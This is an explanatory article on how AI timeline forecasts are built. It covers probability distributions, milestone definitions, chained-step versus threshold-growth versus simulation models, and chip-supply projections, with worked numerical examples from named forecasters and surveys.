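# Breaking an AI timeline forecast into assumptions about chips, compute, talent, coordination and policy

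## What a headline AI timeline forecast claims, and on what conditions

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Forecasters make these estimates by polling researchers, running prediction markets, extending measured trends, or modeling how fast computing power and research will grow. The public usually sees only the headline forecast, a single year or percentage. Nobody could check a headline such as "Superhuman AI researchers in 2027" as it stands, because it doesn't specify what would count as a superhuman researcher, how likely the forecaster thinks 2027 is, or whether the forecast still applies if a government intervenes.

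### One forecast, several dates

Careful forecasters spread their probability over all the years in which the event might happen, usually with some left over for the possibility that it never does. Several dates can summarize this probability distribution. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which that chance reaches 10% and 90%.

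Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the remaining 43% spread thinly over later decades. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, even though the forecaster sees an 80% chance that the event won't happen that year. The cumulative probability is 47% at the end of 2029 and 57% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030. Timeline distributions tend to be lopsided like this because an event that hasn't happened yet can't come much earlier than expected but could come half a century later.

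*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives percentiles from each forecaster's August 2026 distribution for when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. The AC is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
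|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three medians are about two years apart, while the 10th percentiles differ by five months and the 90th percentiles by forty years. Anyone preparing for an early arrival therefore gets almost the same date from all three, but they don't agree on when arrival becomes nearly certain. A headline that gives only the median leaves out both the close agreement on early dates and the wide disagreement on late ones.

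These curves also combine model output with personal judgment. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which announced the simulation behind them, says its authors' overall views come only partly from modelling and otherwise from intuition. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, for example, but he thought that too confident and published 60% and 80%.

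*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known headline forecast in the field, tells a detailed story in which AI takes over its own research during 2027 and goes on to surpass people at every cognitive task. Its title has led to confusion between mode and median, because readers could easily take 2027 for the date the team expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The title year also partly reflects when drafting started. According to Lifland in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the year was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. That median had moved later by the time the scenario came out, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting.

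When the AI Futures Project published newer figures, some press reports mixed medians and modes in measuring the change. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group corrected these reports and conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Several newspapers had also mistaken the default curve on the group's website, which used Lifland's numbers, for Kokotajlo's view. A fair comparison uses the same person's old and new medians for the same event.

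### The quantities behind the date

Many influential forecasts derive their dates from an amount of compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that training GPT-4, from 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵, which is about 67 times as much, or not quite two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

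Chips differ in processing power, so forecasters who count them convert to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). One H100e is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, so 50,000 chips that are twice as powerful count as 100,000 H100e.

Better methods also let developers get the same result with less compute. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If the factor is 3, for example, a result that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain. If a company trains a model on 10²⁶ FLOP with methods nine times as efficient as those of two years before, its effective compute is 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to the older methods.

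The AI Futures Project pointed out in August 2026 that effective compute is undefined until someone chooses a measure of capability, because efficiency here means reaching the same capability with less compute, and deciding what counts as the same requires a test. It added that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability looks "increasingly fraught". By default, its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, instead of effective compute.

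A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach a milestone by projecting effective compute forward and deciding how much of it the milestone requires. This requires five kinds of assumptions. Hardware supply covers how many chips the industry can make and how many of them it can power. Scaling is how much more capable a system becomes when its developers use more compute. Talent covers who does the research and how much of it AI can do in people's place. Coordination concerns the share of the world's chips and researchers that one project can gather. Policy covers government actions that speed up or slow development, and any slowdown that companies agree to among themselves.

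### Which event?

A headline forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a condition before any of those assumptions can be tested against it. The event is the hardest of these to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in circulation and distinguishes three stages that a forecaster might be dating. The first is when a capability exists in at least one system, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products and workflows include the capability. The third is societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

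The stages can be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues recount that in American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. They doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads through the internet and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The AI Futures Project's milestones belong to the first stage, while "transformative AI", meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, belongs to the last.

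AC is the earliest of those milestones, followed by the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is far broader. It at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and could therefore automate all white-collar work. AC and SAR are both defined by a choice that no company is likely to actually face, so a judge would have to infer the answer from how the company works. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than leaving "superhuman" undefined.

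Defining a forecast event precisely enough to check takes work. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a more precise version before anyone could prove the prediction right or wrong, and at the time gave that version a chance of about 6%. This estimate means little without the definition it was made for.

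### Two questions, sixty-nine years apart

The date a forecast gives can depend on which event it describes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, who had all published in one of six leading AI venues the year before. One question, with 1,714 answers, was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the time when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, with 774 answers, was about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

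The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It gave a 10% chance of full automation of labour by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

The two events look almost identical, since occupations consist of tasks and machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to fill every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what produced the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. People who answered the occupation question had first considered four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), which may have made them think of obstacles. They may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" and desk work when they read "task". Or they may have considered adoption, despite being told to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues at RAND lend some support to the last explanation, because they describe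 the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If analysts writing about definitions can read the question that way, some busy respondents probably did too.

Even for the same event, the forecast depended on how the question was asked. The half of respondents who were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while the half who were asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues had no way to tell which form is more accurate and weighted them equally.

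The 2047 figure is the median of a combined distribution. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found where the average crossed 50%. The middle respondent might have named a different date. The figure is also three years old, and the same question had produced 2060 in 2022, so it is poor evidence of what AI researchers believe in December 2026. The sixty-nine-year gap does suggest that a small change of wording can matter more than most of the differences between rival forecasters.

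### If nobody slows it down

Unlike the full-automation question, the HLMI question also assumed that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". This difference is another possible source of the gap.

Even forecasters can lose track of such conditions. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had never been very clear about them. Its supporting documents implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but its forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided to forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the August dates for AC in the table above assume this. The November update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Read literally, the August condition is stricter, because it excludes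 even a permit dispute that delays a data centre by a few months, which the November condition allows.

Dropping the condition changes the claim, and the arithmetic is short:

P(event) = P(event if no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(event if slowdown) × P(slowdown)

A forecaster might give an event in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and put the chance of a slowdown at 25%. These numbers are invented, and finding defensible ones is a separate problem. The overall chance is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 47.5%. The forecaster therefore thinks the event is likely if there is no slowdown, but slightly less likely than not overall. A newspaper reader who sees only "likely in 2027" may think the forecaster puts the overall chance above 50%.

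### The present range, and what divides it

Lifland and colleagues are at the early end. In November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, they all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explained later that month in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a recorded discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

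Expert panels give later dates still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25% chance after 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave a median year of 2047.

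This forecast is also conditional. A 50% chance by 2050 if the event ever happens, combined with an 80% chance that it ever happens, gives a 40% unconditional chance by 2050. For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the published quartiles. This estimate is rough because the medians of two separate questions need not combine this way, but a headline of "experts expect AGI by 2050" is several years too early by the panel's own numbers. The event is also defined in a way that makes it come later than SAR. An AI that a company keeps for its own research could meet the definition of SAR but not this one, which requires a product on sale and a panel that agrees about it.

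Kokotajlo's headline date of 2027 is for the automation of research inside an AI company, while Erdil's date of 2040 is for full automation. The thirteen-year gap can't be split exactly into differences of definition and disagreement, because Patel's summary of Erdil's view gives no matching date for SAR. But both men estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. That is a serious disagreement, but a much narrower one than the headline dates suggest, and Patel reports that both regarded the difference as not huge. Erdil's estimate is also consistent with his median of 2040, since a wide distribution can have a late median and still give a one-in-five chance to a very early explosion.

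When two forecasts concern the same event under the same condition, the gap between them can shrink further, even if a headline would report them as a yes and a no. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disputes the AI Futures forecast of SAR in 2027 and puts the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody tried to slow developers down and they still had nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

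Forecasters who agree on definitions still disagree about mechanism. Erdil traced the dispute to the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed outside data could improve AI research in a self-reinforcing way for many orders of magnitude. He gave that a 10–20% chance over the next three years. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) places the dispute at the step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines usually argue that AI may excel at AI research but then have to wait for data from other fields, which it cannot generate by itself. METR's findings concern progress towards automated research, so by this argument they should bring a forecast of SAR forward but leave the length of the next step unchanged. That seems right about what the findings are evidence for, though it doesn't settle how long the next step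 will take. Sarma and colleagues similarly judge that, across the field, definitions explain some of the disagreement, but people with similar training still draw very different conclusions from the same data.

The November update by Lifland and colleagues is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The subtitle gives a date without a probability or a condition, and an intelligence explosion is a larger event than SAR, the milestone the group mainly forecasts. In the discussion with Erdil, Kokotajlo called the full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027. If he meant SAR, his full forecast, as of November 2026, is a slightly better than 50% chance that in 2027 at least one AI company will, for the first time, have automated researchers so capable that it would rather rely on them alone than employ the world's best human researchers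 without AI. The forecast is conditional on no government or company substantially and deliberately slowing development.

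## Choosing the form of the breakdown: required steps, growth towards a threshold, or a simulation

Once a headline forecast has a definite event, date, probability and condition, anyone who wants to test it has to decide how its assumptions combine. Some forecasters multiply the probabilities of the required steps. Others divide the remaining distance to a threshold by the rate of progress towards it. Still others simulate AI development, so that progress in one year changes the rate of progress in the next. Two people who agree about chips, algorithms and researchers can still reach very different answers if they combine those beliefs differently.

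### Multiplying the required steps

If an event needs A, B and C all to happen, the chain rule of probability gives its chance:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

P(B given A) is the chance of B if A has already happened, which may be very different from the chance of B as things look today. For example, a country might have a 5% chance of building fifty power stations in ten years, but a 60% chance if a new industry is already paying several times the usual price for electricity.

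Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, applied the rule to a demanding event. The paper, written for an essay contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour and is in use at scale. Sanders worked at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and both expected stunning progress in AI that would still not meet this definition. They listed ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. The last column of the table shows the overall probability when that row's step is set to 100% and the other nine are unchanged.

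| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Main reason | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Nobody knows how yet, but progress is promising | 0.67% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years of real-world feedback | 1.0% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | Hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and may gain only two | 2.5% |
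| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Basic tasks remain unsolved after decades | 0.67% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | The need could be 100,000 silicon wafers or a billion | 0.87% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Governments will react to lost jobs and security fears | 0.57% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | An expensive superintelligence might advise going slower | 0.44% |
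| No derailment by war | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, and AGI raises the risk of war | 0.57% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | Engineered pathogens become easier to make | 0.44% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | About a 10% chance of a depression, and half would delay AGI enough | 0.42% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Changing one of them changes the total in the same proportion, so doubling the 16% to 32% doubles the total to 0.8%. Assuming that war poses no danger adds less than 0.2 percentage points. A single probability of zero would make the total zero, but raising a single probability can't take the total above 2.5%, which it would reach if the least likely step were certain.

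The ten steps would have to average about 79% (as a geometric mean) to give a combined probability of 10%, and 93% to give an even chance. In the table they average 58%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that readers would struggle to get above 10%. They also admitted that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated" to give a low answer.

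The chain makes it easy to find where two people disagree. It also draws attention to futures in which AI makes enormous progress but the stated event still doesn't happen. But it covers only one date, and a different deadline requires ten new estimates. One author says the paper gives 41% for 2100, and his own offhand guess for 2053 was 3%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments that reach a tiny probability by multiplying together the probabilities of many stages. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and arrived at about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the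 other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky thinks the usual cause is that people don't really condition the later probabilities on the earlier steps having happened. Silver was probably picturing the weak candidate he saw in August, when he should have pictured one who had already won the early contests. Even people who know to do this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.

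A simple case shows the size of this error. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views of AI, one in which each of five steps has a 90% chance and one in which each has a 20% chance. The correct probability for each step taken alone is then 55%, and multiplying five of these gives 5%. But success at one step is evidence for the optimistic view, so the probability of each later step should rise. Given the earlier successes, the five probabilities should be 55%, 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 30%, about six times the first result.

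People are also reluctant to give high numbers. The markets' 74% corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of winning enough delegates, followed by an 80% chance of surviving the convention. Without a market to support them, those figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who had learned that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% can't give a ten-step event more than an 11% chance, however likely it is. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected their readers to hit a similar ceiling.

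The remaining mistake is to treat an optional step as required. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the same argument, points out that Trump won so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place.

The chain rule is a theorem, and every mistake on Yudkowsky's list is in the numbers or the choice of steps. Yudkowsky used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work as an "egregious" example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases of the method working or failing before anyone called it a fallacy. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. One famous failure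 and one person's recollection are weak evidence about how well the method usually performs. Finding one of the listed mistakes in a particular chain is a better reason to distrust it than the number of its stages.

Listing many alternative routes can inflate a probability just as easily. If an event can happen by any one of several routes, and no two can happen together, their probabilities add:

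P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

Giving each of eight routes a modest-sounding 10% chance adds up to an 80% chance of the event. If the right figure for each was 2%, the total should have been 16%. People rarely write this sum out. They tend to say instead that the event could happen in many ways, which also inflates the estimate but gives readers no number to check.

### Objections to the ten steps

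Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this criticism, asking whether they had overlooked parallel routes or used probabilities that weren't conditional. They declared themselves "innocent of both sins". For instance, their 46% for chips and power assumes that the world builds factories and power plants far faster than it does now. They also raised their probabilities for regulation and war because they expected governments to react to AGI.

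Readers on an online forum found steps in the paper whose probabilities did not seem properly conditioned on the earlier ones. One argued that the 70% for the "no war" step relied heavily on Taiwan's present dominance in chipmaking, although an earlier step had already assumed a massive expansion of chip production. One author called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might have stayed too close to today's distribution of factories. The same critic pointed out that the paper gives the first five steps only about a 1% chance of all happening by 2043, so if they do happen, it will probably be just before the deadline, with little time left for a war or a pandemic to interfere. The author replied that derailments are delays along the way, in a world otherwise on course. That reply makes the order of the steps coherent, but it also means that the "no war" step is an allowance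 for years lost to war.

The critic then asked why the list had five ways for events to push AI off course and none for events to put it back on course. An international race, an economic boom or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI might put it back. If each of the three has a 5% chance and the forecast's other numbers are unchanged, the total rises from 0.4% to between 14% and 15%. Even at 1% each, it is above 3%. The author agreed that including such scenarios gives much higher numbers and called it very reasonable to include them. The calculation shows that the 0.4% depends on leaving out helpful events, but nearly all of the 14% comes from three invented figures of 5%, so it has the weakness of any long list of routes.

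Another commenter disputed the choice of event, arguing that an AI able to threaten humanity doesn't have to work for $25 an hour or have a robot body. Removing those two steps raises the total from 0.4% to 4%, and also removing the expansion of chips and power raises it to 9%. The authors had followed the contest's main definition and said that a looser one would have led them to higher probabilities. This disagreement is about which question to ask, whereas the objections about conditioning and missing routes are reasons to distrust the 0.4% even as an answer to the authors' question.

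### Growth towards a threshold

The most damaging objection to the framework was that several of its ten steps are quantities that can make up for one another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips AI needs, and cheaper chips make up for inefficient algorithms.

Suppose AI has to become a million times (six orders of magnitude) more cost-effective by some date. Better chips, higher spending and better algorithms are each expected to contribute about two orders of magnitude, and each is as likely to exceed that figure as to fall short of it. If the three are independent and their uncertainty is symmetrical, the chance that all of them reach two is one in eight. But the chance that their total reaches six is one in two, because a surplus in one can cover a shortfall in another. Conditioning each probability on the earlier ones doesn't fix this, because the chain rule still gives the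 chance that every input meets its own target, and the forecast depends only on the total.

The authors replied that they had averaged over a wide range of possible compute needs before settling on their estimates. This is fair for the cost step, since the 16% combines uncertainty about software and hardware, but each of the other steps still has to succeed.

A threshold model adds the contributions together and asks when the sum will be large enough:

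years left = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Measured in orders of magnitude, the yearly gain is the sum of the gains from each source. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that software becomes five times as efficient each year. Effective compute would therefore grow 13-fold a year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude. At that pace, a milestone five orders of magnitude away would take about four and a half years to reach, and each further order of magnitude would add about eleven months.

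The research organisation Epoch AI built an interactive forecast of this kind with four adjustable parts. Two of them, spending on training and the price-performance of hardware, determine the physical compute available each year. The third, algorithmic progress, converts this into effective compute, and the fourth is an estimate of how much effective compute transformative AI requires. Because each part is a range, the forecast gives a probability of transformative AI for each year. Epoch AI considers its model most similar to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, which estimated the compute requirement by comparison with the human brain.

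In a model of growth towards a threshold, anyone can calculate the delay if an input falls short of expectations, and one set of assumptions covers every date. The usual error is to treat the threshold or the growth rate as better known than it is. If the milestone could be anywhere from three to twelve orders of magnitude away, the METR growth rates imply a wait of anywhere from less than three years to almost eleven, and more precise data on chips would hardly narrow that range. Growth also slows when money, power or factories run short. If the growth rate halves after three years in the example with five orders of magnitude to go, the wait lengthens from four and a half years to six.

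A forecast based on growth towards a threshold can track a quantity other than compute. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model that tracks uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1. It has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling of uplift minus 1 every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

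If AC requires an uplift of 32, the median figure from the group's full simulation, the wait increases by less than four months. Starting from a present uplift of 1.04, roughly the lowest Kokotajlo considers possible, more than doubles the wait, to 44 months. The forecast is therefore much more sensitive to errors in the present uplift than to errors in the threshold, and a forecaster using the model should spend most effort on measuring how much AI helps programmers now.

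### Simulating the feedback

The threshold formula takes the growth rate as given, but AI that speeds up AI research would raise that rate before reaching the threshold. A co-author of the 0.4% estimate suggested that the biggest disagreement with their main critic was over how fast this self-improvement would be, and the critic agreed. A simulation accounts for this feedback by calculating progress over a short period, working out how much research the improved AI can now do, and using that to calculate progress over the next period.

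Thomas Kwa's model, in the METR note, is small enough to follow in full. Its central equation amounts to this:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, L the number of human researchers, C compute, and f the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so their labour is twice as effective when AI does half the work and a hundred times as effective when it does 99%. The exponent α limits how much this speeds up research. At 0.2, which is within Kwa's range, a hundredfold gain in labour raises the growth rate only 2.5-fold. The exponent ζ similarly limits the effect of compute. β represents ideas getting harder to find. Across Kwa's range for β, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by between 19% and 50%, with the other inputs fixed.

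A second equation completes a feedback loop by making f rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. Better software automates more research, and the extra labour improves the software further. Kwa's range for the slope implies that effective compute must grow by between three and a little over eight orders of magnitude to take AI from automating half of research tasks to automating 99%, so the simulation still depends on an uncertain threshold. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032.

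The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in Kwa's model. It treats coding and research judgement as separate skills and divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

To forecast when coding will be automated, the original version began with METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It extended this trend to the horizon that an automated coder (AC) would need, then adjusted for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research along the way. The measured horizons and past compute growth are data, but the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers is a guess.

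The shape of the trend is also an assumption. If AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, the horizon must eventually become infinite, so the group preferred a curve that grows faster than an exponential. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that switching to a plain exponential, with his other settings unchanged, moved the model's date for AC from 2029 to 2034. According to Kwa, changing the parameter that controls the curve's acceleration can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

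In August 2026 the group added company revenue and coding uplift as two more ways to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, and gave uplift the most weight. Revenue is easy to observe, but someone has to guess how much revenue would correspond to AC. Uplift estimates come from staff surveys, experiments and the forecasters' judgement.

**Automating research taste.** An AC can carry out any experiment quickly, but someone still has to choose the experiments and learn from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. This stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Its length depends on how good the AC's taste already is, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research. The forecasters estimated the speed of improvement from how fast AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures, which is indirect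 evidence. They know much less about the effect of the shortage. Their 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the ordinary pace.

**Self-improvement.** After SAR, AI does all the research on its own successors. Better taste speeds up research, while new ideas become harder to find, and the speed of this stage depends largely on which effect is stronger. If the first doubling of research speed takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months when each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and 13 years when each takes 1.2 times as long. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, and counting only improvements in taste, the median ratio was 1.2, but the doublings became faster in 38% of the simulations. The full model also lets compute grow, which shortens the slow cases. Nobody has observed this stage, so the numbers for it are based mostly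 on judgement, and Kokotajlo said that he trusted the model less here than on the date of AC.

Only a simulation can show whether automated research accelerates or slows down, but its errors are hard to see from outside. The model behind *AI 2027*, with Lifland's median settings, predicted that a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than AC) would arrive in January 2027. The AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. The group attributes about one year of that five-year difference to new parameter estimates, another to lower projections of compute and staff, and the other three to changes in the model's structure. The old model omitted the compute needed for experiments and the diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. By comparison, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), released three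 months after the new model, moved Kokotajlo's median for AC about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Kwa concluded that the AI Futures Model's results hold up fairly well in a simpler model, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The agreement between the two models is some reassurance against bugs but weaker evidence about the world, because Kwa based the simpler model on the other and chose the parameters largely by educated guesswork. Both models are also hard to test against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

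Other simulations follow the feedback through the wider economy. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy wrote a report on how fast AI might transform the economy, and Epoch AI coded the accompanying Full Takeoff Model. Readers can run the model with their own numbers in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson's model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. One of its main inputs is the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of these tasks and one that can do all of them.

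Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds investment. Its three parts convert spending into effective compute, effective compute into automated work, and automated work into economic output, some of which pays for more chips and research. Neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model includes this loop. *GATE* assumes that a benevolent planner chooses investment to maximise everyone's consumption over time, though an optional setting makes the planner undervalue research. Real companies compete, borrow and misjudge demand, so the default run is a better guide to what heavy investment could achieve than to when companies will make it. The team also acknowledges that the model ignores data shortages and treats work as a fixed list of tasks.

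### A rule for choosing

An assumption is a required step and belongs in a chain if its failure would prevent the event from happening by the date, whatever else went well. It belongs in a threshold sum if its failure would only delay the event and faster progress elsewhere could make up the loss. A simulation is worth its extra parameters when AI is likely to change the speed of its own development substantially before the milestone.

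Avoiding a lasting and effective worldwide ban on large training runs could be a required step. A war that closes Taiwan's chip factories for three years is a delay, so the forecaster should subtract the lost growth from the total growth towards the threshold. Chip supply, the share of it that one project controls, and algorithmic progress also belong in that total. Many forecasts need more than one form. For example, a forecast might use a threshold model for development without a slowdown and a separate probability that a slowdown occurs.

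A forecaster can test whether feedback matters for a particular date by running the simulation twice, once with feedback and once with AI's contribution to research frozen at today's level. If the two dates are close, the threshold formula is good enough, and more people can check it. The AI Futures Project reports that its three-number uplift model and its full simulation give similar dates for AC. There is no such shortcut for the time from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), where forecasters disagree mostly about how strong the feedback is.

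## Hardware supply: chips, memory, packaging and electricity

Threshold models and simulations both need a figure for the world's physical compute in each future year. People often assume only that there will be enough chips. Nobody can check this until the forecaster says how much processing power is enough, by what date, and whether the chips must be running by then or only sold. A claim such as "By the end of 2027, the world's AI chips will have the processing power of 100 million Nvidia H100s" is much easier to test.

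*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

Dean got this rate by multiplying two others. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much computing for their size, and manufacturers would produce 1.65 times as much total chip area. The 1.35 is a historical trend that Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's Rubin chip looked likely to be six times as powerful as the H100 and 2.4 times as large, so it would do 2.5 times as much computing for its size after three years, or about 1.35 times as much each year. The 1.65 is Dean's estimate of how fast packaging and memory production could expand. A critic who disputes one of these rates can change it and recalculate the total. For example, if chip area grew only 1.3-fold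 a year, the 8.5 million H100e that Dean estimated for the end of 2024 would become about 46 million by the end of 2027, instead of about 97 million.

### The forecast against later estimates

At 2.25-fold growth a year, 10 million H100e in March 2025 becomes about 18 million by December, the same figure as in Dean's yearly table. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million by then. Fewer were running, because new chips take time to install. About 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a range of half a quarter to two quarters for Nvidia chips, with a median of about one, so 16 million is the better guess.

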